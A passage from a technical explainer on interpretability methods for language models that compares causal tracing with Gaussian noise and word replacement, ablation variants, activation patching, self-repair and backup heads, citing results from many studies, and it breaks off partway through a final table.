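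Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. They used GPT-2 XL, with Gaussian noise and probability as the metric, as Meng and colleagues did. The window's peak was 1.40 times the sum's for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring the MLPs one at a time gave only a weak peak at layer 15. The window's peak was also typically at least 20% higher than the sum's in the other settings, which included logit differences, so the shape of the probability curve can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and treating any result from a window as the joint effect of all its layers.

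Besides the window results, another experiment by Meng and colleagues points to the MLPs. They restored one hidden state while holding the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. When they fixed the attention outputs instead, they saw no such change. An early state at the end of the name therefore seems to affect the answer mainly through the MLPs that come after it.

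### Gaussian noise or a similar word?

A researcher can also corrupt the prompt by replacing the subject with a similar one, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". The new prompt is an ordinary sentence, so its hidden states stay in-distribution. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with Gaussian noise on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with word replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

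This doesn't by itself show that noise is misleading, because the two corruptions remove different information. Changing the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous landmark in a European city. Noise can remove that too, so restoring a state can recover more information. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about prompts that name Angela Merkel or Joe Biden as a country's leader. Patching between these prompts finds the components that handle the difference between the two people, but misses any that would treat both the same, such as those that recognise that the answer is a country.

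The sentences about John and Mary provide the better evidence that noise disrupts the model. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name gave it an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Replacing the word kept the pattern but swapped the two names' roles.

Undamaged heads would also produce an even split if they no longer had any information about which name was repeated. But Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that normally supply this information. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, the score was 1.04 after word replacement and only 0.49 after noise. If missing information had been the only problem, restoring it should have worked about equally well in both cases. Noise also made a first-layer head appear to harm the answer, although this head normally helps by detecting the repeated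 name.

Noise and word replacement sometimes identify largely different components. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model has to continue with a later year, the attention heads that Zhang and Nanda found with noise overlapped little with those they found with word replacement. The word replacement results agreed better with earlier research on this task.

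But noise does not always exaggerate the peak. When GPT-J solved additions and subtractions, replacing the numbers with different ones gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did, and on multiplications the two methods gave nearly the same results. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement whenever a suitable substitute exists, but they do not call the results from noise illusory.

The choice of outcome measure also affects which location appears most important. Zhang and Nanda used noise on factual prompts and summed the MLP effects over all layers at each part of the subject's name. The total at the last subject token was 1.74 times the total at the middle tokens when they measured effects by probability, but 0.77 times when they used logit difference. Meng and colleagues' emphasis on the last token may therefore come partly from their use of probabilities.

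### How much noise does tracing need?

Causal tracing needs enough noise to make the model answer wrongly, because restoring a hidden state cannot repair an answer that is still correct. One standard deviation of noise was too little for Meng and colleagues for this reason. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, who credit the finding to Zhang and Nanda, a model can recover the correct completion when the noise is slightly weaker than the usual three standard deviations. A direct noise test has no minimum noise level, because it is also a result if the answer stays correct under weak noise.

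Many studies report the indirect effect as a share of the total effect, so weak noise also causes the problem with ratios described earlier.

Stronger noise makes failure more certain but is more likely to push the model off-distribution. In some models, no noise level may be strong enough to cause failure without also pushing the model off-distribution. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from a collider. With Gaussian noise at levels from 0.05 to 2 times the standard deviation of the input data, the classifier always became highly confident of the same class. The total effect had the opposite sign from the effect of realistic corruptions, so the recovery scores were not comparable. The paper attributes this to training data from a narrow range of momentum. Language models train on far more varied inputs,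 so they may tolerate noise better, but ordinary text doesn't produce noised embeddings either.

### Do the results survive other kinds of noise?

In their original paper, Meng and colleagues also tried adding noise to both the subject and the token after it. The effects were somewhat smaller but still concentrated at the end of the name. The researchers found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although the peak was at different layers.

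They also replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise between −3 and 3 standard deviations. The effects were smaller but still large enough to trace. Uniform noise over this range has a standard deviation about 1.7 times that of the embeddings, so it is a little over half as strong as the usual noise. This result seems to conflict with the report that slightly weaker noise lets the model recover. Both findings can be true if the model recovers on some prompts but fails on enough others to keep the average effect large.

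A third kind of noise matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings. Apart from the added mean, this noise is about as long as the spherical noise at one standard deviation, which was too weak, but its effects were large enough to trace. This fits the finding in GPT-2 small that perturbations with realistic covariance change the output more than perturbations of the same length drawn evenly from all directions.

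These checks are good evidence that the peak's location does not depend on the exact shape of the noise. They don't answer Zhang and Nanda's objection, because every variation still adds noise and none replaces the subject with another real subject. *Where To Look?* (2026) varied the type of corruption more widely in models that process images, using first diffusion noise and then blur. Its main result, a weak correlation between causal importance and spatial alignment, held for most models under both. But in LLaVA-NeXT the correlation changed from 0.042 to −0.022, so the type of corruption can affect individual measurements.

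Researchers also disagree about how general the pattern is. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall a fact at the end of the subject's name and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced prompts that test grammar, such as whether "this" or "these" fits a noun. They could not distinguish an early site from a late one in these prompts, and many factual prompts did not show the division either.

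### Tracing in newer models

Researchers still use causal tracing in 2026, often with noise of three standard deviations. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, used it to study how models weigh conflicting sources. Their prompts contained a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates. One source supported its estimate with statistics, which were sometimes impossible. Pradhan and Goley added noise to the tokens that described this source's methods and statistics, then restored groups of tokens one layer at a time. In Qwen 32B, the description tokens mattered most in the lower layers and the output position mattered most in the upper layers, much as in factual recall.

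The recovery curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical, which fits Pradhan and Goley's other evidence that the model does not check the numbers. They measured the expected first digit of the model's estimate, so a high recovery score means that the estimate moved back towards its clean value, even if the model's answer stayed the same. They also limited the most extreme scores to allow for cases where the noise barely changed the estimate.

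Other studies have extended causal tracing to new kinds of knowledge and new architectures. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules given as a formula, a description or a concrete instance. In GPT-J, the last token of the subject mattered most for all three forms, but the peak was at layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions and at layers 13–15 for instances. Two Qwen models showed nearly the same split. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applied the three runs to SpiritLM, which handles both speech and text.

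*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* studies models that split each MLP into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. It restores the combined output of the experts at the final token and measures how much this changes the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. It chooses layers using one set of facts and tests them on another.

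Masked diffusion models are the largest change of architecture. They start from a row of blank "mask" tokens and fill them in over several steps. Their attention works in both directions, so noise on the subject can also affect earlier tokens. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of similar size. They added eight mask tokens after each prompt, ran the model once, and measured the answer's probability at the first mask.

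In all four models, the main site was the MLPs of the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject, but restoring it repaired much less of the damage in the diffusion models. Tracing gives sharper peaks for facts that a model predicts with high probability, so Park and Jo checked whether confidence explained the difference by comparing facts with similar clean probabilities. LLaDA's peak was still only 18–57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as that of Qwen, the model it was initialised from. For facts with a clean probability between 0.4 and 0.5, for instance, restoration recovered 78% of the lost probability in LLaMA and 14% in LLaDA.

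Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread factual recall over more layers and positions. That is the most natural reading, but attention in both directions could also explain the result. After the researcher restores a state in the subject's name, corrupted information can return to that position from later tokens, not only from earlier ones as in an ordinary model. A clean state might then repair less even if recall were just as concentrated. Repeating the comparison with word replacement could help separate the two explanations, because the surrounding states would no longer be off-distribution.

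## Do ablation and activation patching pick out the same states?

Ablation and activation patching often pick out different states because they remove and insert different information. An answer can stay the same when a state is ablated but change when that state is replaced with one from another prompt. Both methods replace a state completely, whereas small noise leaves most of it in place, so noise at a site can leave an answer unchanged even if ablation there changes it.

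### What each method removes and adds

Zero ablation sets a state to a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the average state over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the state from another input picked at random. Activation patching likewise uses the state from another input, but the researcher chooses that input to differ from the original in one particular way. Heimersheim and Nanda also use "resample ablation" for patching from a chosen prompt, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

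Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between ablation and activation patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The hidden states for this prompt contain several pieces of information, including that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Ablation can break the answer if the model needed any of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation changes only the language.

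| Intervention | Removes | Keeps | Adds | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | Some fine detail | Most of the state | A small random vector | Is the answer sensitive to small changes here? |
| Zero ablation | The whole state | Nothing | Zeros, which the model may never produce here | Does the answer survive the loss of the whole state? |
| Mean ablation | Whatever is specific to this input | What the reference inputs have in common | An average that may match no real input | Does the answer need information specific to this input? |
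| Resample ablation | Whatever is specific to this input | What the two inputs happen to share | Details of an unrelated input | Does the answer survive another input's details? |
| Patching from a chosen prompt | One chosen piece of information | What the two prompts share | The other prompt's version of it | Does this state pass on that difference? |

Most published ablations remove the output of one component, such as an attention head, rather than a whole hidden state. This is a milder intervention because it leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

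The size of the change doesn't explain the differences between the methods. Let $\mu$ be the average state at a site and $V$ the average squared distance of states from it. The average squared distance that each replacement moves a state is

$$\text{zero: } \|\mu\|^2 + V \qquad \text{mean: } V \qquad \text{resample: } 2V$$

At the site in the earlier example, states are about 100 units long but lie only 10 units from their average. Zero ablation moves a state by 100 units, resample ablation by about 14 and mean ablation by 10. Noise at a fifth of the state's length moves it by 20 units, twice as far as mean ablation. But in a state with 4,096 numbers, that noise typically changes any one direction by only about 0.3 units, while mean ablation removes everything in the state that distinguishes this input from the others. The answer could therefore easily stay the same under the noise but change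 under mean ablation.

### Missing information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways replacing a state can do damage. It can delete information the model needed, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. If a researcher replaces a state that encodes "Mary" with one that encodes "Alice", the model loses the right name and also receives a wrong one. A zero vector can spoof too, if later layers respond to it in a way they never do on ordinary inputs.

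Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement doesn't depend on the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Adding noise is partial, because the noised state still depends on the input. Patching from a matched prompt is also partial, since the two prompts share most of their words.

To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they search for the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least:

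$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction for input $X$, $M(X,a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. No total ablation can do less damage on average than fixing the component at the best constant. Resample ablation, for instance, in effect draws a constant at random, and every constant does at least as much damage on average as the best one. Since all total ablations delete the same information, any extra damage must come from spoofing.

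Li and Janson tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. Most of the damage from these three standard ablations was therefore not due to missing information.

They also compared each ablation's ranking of components with the ranking from patching in prompts with different names. On this task, the rank correlation was lowest, at 0.590, for zero ablation, the common practice of setting activations to zero. It was 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.907 for the best constant.

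The best constant can encode whatever all the test inputs have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a name, so the test can't detect whether the model relies on the component for that information. Mean ablation has the same limitation.

### When does the choice of ablation matter?

In some experiments, zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by 40.6 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, compared with about 6 points for zeroing five random heads.

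Zero and mean ablation can agree simply because they insert nearly the same value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy drops from the two methods on tests of grammar. The correlation was at least 0.988 in most models, including Llama and Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with the highest correlations, the average activations were close to zero, so the agreement is little evidence that zero is a neutral choice. GPT-2's averages are often far from zero, which may be one reason why Li and Janson found such large differences in GPT-2 small.

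The same study shows why ablations need controls. Mean-ablating the units selected for grammar lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%.

The choice of replacement value also affects how well ablation finds particular components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, by removing heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its ranking of heads scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with Gaussian values and 0.753 with the mean. The Gaussian values replaced the head's activation, so that version was an ablation, not a noise test. Among methods that rank components by gradients, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that those that did well when tested with patching did much worse when tested with zero ablation.

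### Swapping a component or deleting it

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, ran both interventions on the same components and compared the results on one scale. They took a factual prompt and replaced what one attention or MLP layer added at the last token, either with zeros or with the same layer's output on another prompt. The other prompt was one of the ten most similar in its margin and in how much each layer contributed directly to the answer. For each intervention they calculated

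$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y')^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the normal margin and $Y'$ the margin after the intervention. The denominator is the average squared difference between the margins of two prompts drawn at random. A score of 1 therefore means that editing this one component changes the margin as much as switching to a random prompt would.

In GPT-2 small, the first layer's MLP ranked first of 24 components when its output was swapped for its output on another prompt (a score of about 0.18), but only ninth under zero ablation (about 0.08). For example, the model normally completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with the correct word, "Yahoo". When the researchers inserted the first MLP's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from 1st place to 95th.

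Guo and colleagues worked out what the component passed on by choosing other prompts that shared either the subject or the relation. For the first MLP, the swap score was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when the prompts shared the subject, and 0.081 when they shared the relation. The first MLP therefore mainly passes on the relation, such as "is owned by". This is not very surprising, because only one attention layer comes before it, and its output at the last token probably depends mostly on the last word. For the attention layer at layer 9, sharing the subject had the larger effect, reducing the score from 0.067 to 0.014.

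Guo and colleagues treat the extra effect of a swap over zeroing as evidence that the component carries content, while Li and Janson treat the harm from inserted information as contamination. They are answering different questions. If wrong content from a component makes the model's answer worse, later layers must be reading that component, so patching is the better test of whether the model uses a state. But the model may still be able to answer without the component, and the smaller effect of zeroing suggests that it partly can, so ablation is the better test of whether the model needs a state.

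### Three maps of the same failure

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* compared three ways of deciding which layer is responsible when a model fails. The disturbances were errors in the input text and not noise on hidden states. They included typos, scanning errors, wrong capitals and homophones. For every layer of five models, the study measured:

1. **Sensitivity:** how much the average hidden state changed direction, calculated as one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and disturbed states.
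2. **Causality:** the share of broken answers that became correct again when the researchers restored the clean state at that layer.
3. **Repair:** the change in accuracy after they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in a window of five layers around it.

The study also checked whether patching worked properly in each model. Restoring the clean states at every layer should bring back every lost answer, so a low recovery rate points to a fault in the procedure. One possible cause is that a typo changes how a word splits into tokens, so that positions in the two runs no longer match. Only Phi-3.5 and Llama-3 reached the required 80%. These are the rank correlations across layers:

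| Model | Recovery with all layers restored | Sensitivity and causality | Sensitivity and repair | Causality and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.881 | −0.550 | +0.482 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.723 | +0.631 | −0.642 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.752 | +0.685 | −0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | +0.025 | +0.413 | −0.167 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | +0.389 | +0.091 | +0.735 |

Patching worked best in the early layers, at layers 1–8 in Phi-3.5 and layer 1 in Llama-3. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen, the states moved most in the late layers. Adapters worked best in the deepest layers of Phi-3.5, Qwen and Llama-3, where they raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. In the middle layers, they lowered it by up to 7.8 points.

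The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. Part of the effect may also come from the architecture. Restoring an early layer lets the model recompute everything above it from clean states, while restoring a late layer leaves the earlier damage where later tokens can still attend to it. Patching would then give early layers higher scores even if no layer were special. That alone would produce a negative correlation in a model where the damage grows with depth.

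The result for Phi-3.5 is also puzzling. According to the study, typos disturb this model's embeddings and early layers most, roughly where patching works best. This suggests a positive correlation. The two findings are compatible only if the disturbance drops sharply just after the embeddings.

The study concludes that the layers its diagnostics pick out are the worst places for an adapter. Its results only partly support this for patching. In Phi-3.5, an adapter lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in layers 0–4 and 0.9 points in layers 5–9, but by 5.3 points in layers 10–14.

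Fine-tuning produces a similar mismatch. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They used a gradient estimate of patching to find the components that mattered most for each task. The layers containing these components were largely not the ones that fine-tuning had changed most.

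### Does a successful patch show that the state carried the answer?

Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, tested whether a clean state, taken from a run without a misleading prompt, must contain the right answer if it repairs a wrong one. The test used maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B normally solved but got wrong under misleading prompts. Tai replaced a single hidden state, at one layer and the first generated token, with the clean state. As controls, Tai inserted a random Gaussian vector with a matched standard deviation, a vector of zeros, or a clean state from a different layer.

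Each number is the share of 100 problems that the replacement repaired. Without a patch the share would be zero, because Tai selected problems that the model got wrong.

| Site | Clean state | Random vector | Zeros | Clean state from another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, layer 14 | 45% | 42.3% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 26 | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B, layer 16 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |

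The two Llama3 rows used different misleading prompts. In the first two rows, a random vector worked about as well as the clean state. The rest of the prompt still contained the whole problem, so the replacement may have interrupted the path to the wrong answer and let the model solve the problem as usual.

The quantity that matters is the clean-minus-random contrast:

$$D = p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{random}}$$

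The difference was +2.7 percentage points at the first site (95% interval −6.7 to +12.0), −2 points at the second (−15 to +11), and +18 points at the third (+8 to +28). The content of the clean state did seem to help at the third site, although Tai tried only one set of random vectors.

A researcher can't measure this contrast with clean patches alone, however many they run. Suppose clean patches repair 45% of the answers. Random vectors might also repair 45%, making $D$ zero, or they might repair 5%, making $D$ 40 points. An experiment with only clean patches would produce the same data in both cases. Patching every layer and finding a sharp peak wouldn't help, because the peak describes only $p_{\text{clean}}$. Tai proves more generally that any fixed rule that uses only the clean results gives the wrong verdict in at least one case.

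A contrast near zero doesn't prove that the clean state has no advantage. Before the test, Tai set 25 percentage points as the threshold for a large advantage. The interval for the first site excludes an advantage that large but not one of 10 points. Tai also derives a number of problems that is enough to place $D$ on the correct side of a threshold:

$$n = \frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the true contrast and the threshold, and $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of error. If $\alpha = 5\%$ and the true contrast is zero, 119 problems are enough for a threshold of 25 points, and 738 are enough for a threshold of 10 points.

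States from other problems are another useful control. At the Qwen site, Tai inserted one state from a different problem into 31 runs. It repaired 55% of the answers, compared with 61% for each problem's own clean state, 39% for random vectors and 16% for zeros. The sample is small, but a single state from a different problem can't have contained the right answers to all the problems it repaired.

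The same caution applies to noise tests that repair wrong answers. If random noise at a site corrects the answer, the original state may have been causing the error, but the test doesn't show where the right answer came from.

### Pushing one direction or replacing the whole state

*Causal Tongue-Tie* applied three interventions to the same state in Qwen2.5-7B, at layer 27, and each gave a different impression of it. The questions were about cause and effect, and the prompt's evidence contradicted common sense. The researchers first found a direction that separated ordinary commonsense questions from versions with cause and effect swapped.

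The model's next-token probabilities normally differ between a question and its swapped version. In a test on 30 pairs of questions, removing this direction reduced the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities by 96.3%, whereas removing a random direction increased it by 0.7%.

Pushing the state along the direction had almost no effect on the answers. The researchers set the state's component along that direction to the average for commonsense questions, then to two standard deviations above that average. Accuracy on 80 questions was 50.0% before the push, and 51.2% and 48.7% at these two settings. With so few questions, the test could have missed a change of up to about ten percentage points. The two results are compatible because the KL divergence can change a lot without changing any answers.

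The third intervention was run on the 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly. It replaced the whole state at the last token with one from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 0 to 0.571, compared with 0.310 when the state came from a randomly chosen question and 0.190 when the average difference between the two kinds of state was added. These controls matter because every original answer was wrong, so any switch between "Yes" and "No" counted as a repair.

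The researchers conclude that the inserted state contained enough information to correct more than half of the answers. But they describe layer 27 as the model's last layer. If they replaced that layer's output, only normalisation and the conversion to logits remained, so the model had to give the other question's answer. The figure of 0.571 would then just be the share of pairs in which that answer happened to be right for the question being tested too. Replacing the state at an earlier layer would be more informative, because the model would still have to combine the inserted state with the rest of the prompt.

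### Removing the neurons that respond most to noise

Noise and ablation can also work together, with noise choosing the candidates and ablation testing them. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, did this with single neurons, meaning individual numbers inside a layer, in work they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text 100 times and scored each neuron $s$ by how much its activation changed on average:

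$$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|A_s^{\text{clean}} - A_{i,s}^{\text{noisy}}\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of noise draws. They then set neurons to zero one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, until the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, removing the selected neurons reduced scores on seven benchmarks to zero.

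The score measures how strongly a neuron responds to noise on the input, whereas a direct noise test measures how strongly the answer responds to noise on a state. A neuron could change a lot without affecting the answer, so the second stage, the ablation, is needed to show that these neurons matter. The ranking was still useful. When Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by gradient or activation size instead, removing as many as 1,000 of them did far less damage.

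The noise was large, with a standard deviation of 5 in every coordinate, and in Llama-3.3-70B the selected set became stable only at that level. The ranking therefore probably reflects what happens when the input is almost completely lost. The score also favours neurons with large activations, because it is not relative to a neuron's usual activation. The researchers repeated the ablations in three number formats and got nearly identical results, which rules out rounding errors but not this bias.

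These neurons are critical to the model as a whole rather than to one answer. For each model, Qin and colleagues found the same set whatever text they used, as long as it was longer than about ten tokens. Removing the neurons causes a general malfunction, so researchers learn little from it about how the model answers a particular question.

The neurons also had to go together. In Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers removed every possible combination of the four neurons they had found:

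| Neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Any one | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 386,563 |

A 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on a single question, the capital of France. With one neuron removed, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74%, and with two removed, 46%. "Paris" was still the top answer both times, so neither removal would have counted as a flip. Removing a third neuron lowered its probability to 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 tokens ranked above it.

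## If no answer flips, is the state unimportant?

No. An answer can survive noise at a site because the model holds the same information elsewhere, because later components make up for the damage, or because later tokens have already read the state. Suppose noise at the last token of "Space Needle" leaves the answer "Seattle" in place. The other tokens of the name may also identify the landmark, a later attention head may contribute more than it usually does, or the end of the prompt may already have received what it needed. (The noise may also have been too weak for the margin, or the state may lie on an activation plateau.)

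### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to separate necessity from sufficiency, and the same gates show what each kind of test misses. A direct noise test on single sites misses parts that can substitute for each other, as in an OR circuit, where either input is enough and disturbing one of them in a clean run has no effect. Causal tracing misses parts that the model needs jointly, because restoring one input to an AND circuit in a corrupted run has no effect while the other is still corrupted.

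Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical AND circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds only when both words are present. If both words are replaced with random ones, restoring the head's output alone does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. With the original words in place, disturbing either input breaks the completion.

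Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such gates among the connections inside GPT-2 small. One search disturbed connections in clean runs, and another restored them in corrupted runs. They labelled a connection AND if only the first search found it, OR if only the second did, and ADDER if both did. An ADDER gate adds up the separate contributions of its inputs.

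On the sentences about John and Mary, removing one connection from an OR gate barely changed the output. This partly follows from how the connections were labeled, since the OR connections were the ones the first search had missed. The functions of the connected components are better evidence. Inputs to an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, as expected of interchangeable backups, while inputs to an AND gate usually came from components with different functions.

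### How two large contributions can both look unimportant

Suppose the correct answer leads its competitor by a margin of 4, with sites A and B each contributing 3 and the rest of the model contributing −2. Noise strong enough to remove one site's contribution leaves a margin of 1, so the answer stays the same. Removing both contributions leaves −2, and the answer flips. Testing one site at a time would find no flips, although each site's contribution equals three quarters of the margin.

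The two sites' contributions simply add up in this example, so there is no backup mechanism. It looks like an OR circuit only because the test counts flips, and either site is enough to keep the margin above zero. If the rest of the model favoured the competitor by 4, the margin would start at 2, and disturbing either site would flip the answer, so the same two sites would look like an AND circuit. In both cases the margin falls by 3 for each disturbed site, so recording margins shows that the contributions add, which can't be seen from flips alone.

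### Self-repair

In some circuits, a component that normally contributes little takes over when another one fails. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* calls this preemption, a term from the philosophy of causation, and distinguishes it from overdetermination, where several sufficient causes are active at once. In the best-known case, when researchers remove the heads in GPT-2 small that copy "Mary" to the output, backup heads in later layers start copying it.

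McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They calculated how much each layer's output directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced that output with the same layer's output from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. Without compensation, the logit should fall by at least the amount the layer had directly added, but for most layers and prompts it fell by less.

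In the examples studied, two responses explained the difference. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Heimersheim and Nanda cite this 70% as the share that backup components restore, but part of it comes from the MLPs counteracting the missing layer less, because there is less to counteract. The MLPs don't take over the layer's work, so they are not backups in the usual sense.

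With 70% repair, disturbing site A in the worked example costs 0.9 instead of 3 and leaves a margin of 3.1. The effect of disturbing both sites depends on which components do the repairing:

| Sites disturbed | Margin without repair | Other components repair 70% of any loss | B repairs 70% of A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| B | 1 | 3.1 | 1 |
| A and B | −2 | 2.2 | −2 |

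Disturbing sites A and B together tests whether B is A's backup. If it is, the disturbance also removes the repair, and the answer flips. If other components repair the damage, the answer survives.

The changes in margin can reveal a backup. Let $\Delta_A$, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_{AB}$ be the changes from disturbing A, B and both. The interaction is

$$I = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

The interaction is zero when nothing repairs the damage or when other components repair a fixed share of it, but −2.1 when B is the backup. A clearly negative interaction means that the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages, as expected from a backup.

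A fixed rate of 70% is a simplification. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers, but its size differed greatly between heads and between tokens. Sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the removal.

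When other components repair the loss, the joint disturbance in the worked example flips the answer only if they repair less than a third of it. Because the amount they repair varies, disturbing the same two sites could flip the answer to one question and not to another, even if the sites' contributions and the margin were identical.

Some of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda cautiously estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. But rescaling both logits cannot prevent a flip, and added noise tends to lengthen the residual stream. Some of the self-repair they measured would therefore not prevent an answer from flipping in a noise test.

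Much of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the removed head, but these neurons varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A researcher therefore can't expect to prevent the repair by removing one fixed set of neurons before the noise test.

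It is unclear why models repair damage that never occurs in normal use. One suggestion was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that many heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it also removes the signal that the job needs doing. If that head fails, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. In support of this, backup heads began copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the main heads normally read. However, some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token, did not seem to have this protection.

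Models can also tolerate the loss of a whole layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, although disturbing the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues suggest that predictions partly combine contributions from many layers, so losing one layer rarely changes the result. Self-repair could also explain the robustness, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Because accuracy still fell by 5–28%, a layer with little effect on most tokens may still decide some of them.

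### The same information at many tokens

Cheng and Zhang studied a model whose behaviour didn't depend on any one of the states they singled out. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five worked examples of a simple task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", followed by a new input. They then tried to make the model perform a different task by inserting hidden states from prompts that demonstrated that task.

Replacing one state at the last token of the examples or the first token of the new input never made the model switch tasks, at any of the 28 layers. Yet from layer 4 onwards, a probe at the last example token identified the task with 100% accuracy. Replacing that token's state at layer 14 with zeros or random values left task accuracy at 100%.

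The noise test gave very different results at the two positions. Cheng and Zhang used Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the activations:

| Position | Layers | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the examples | 0–27 | 0% |
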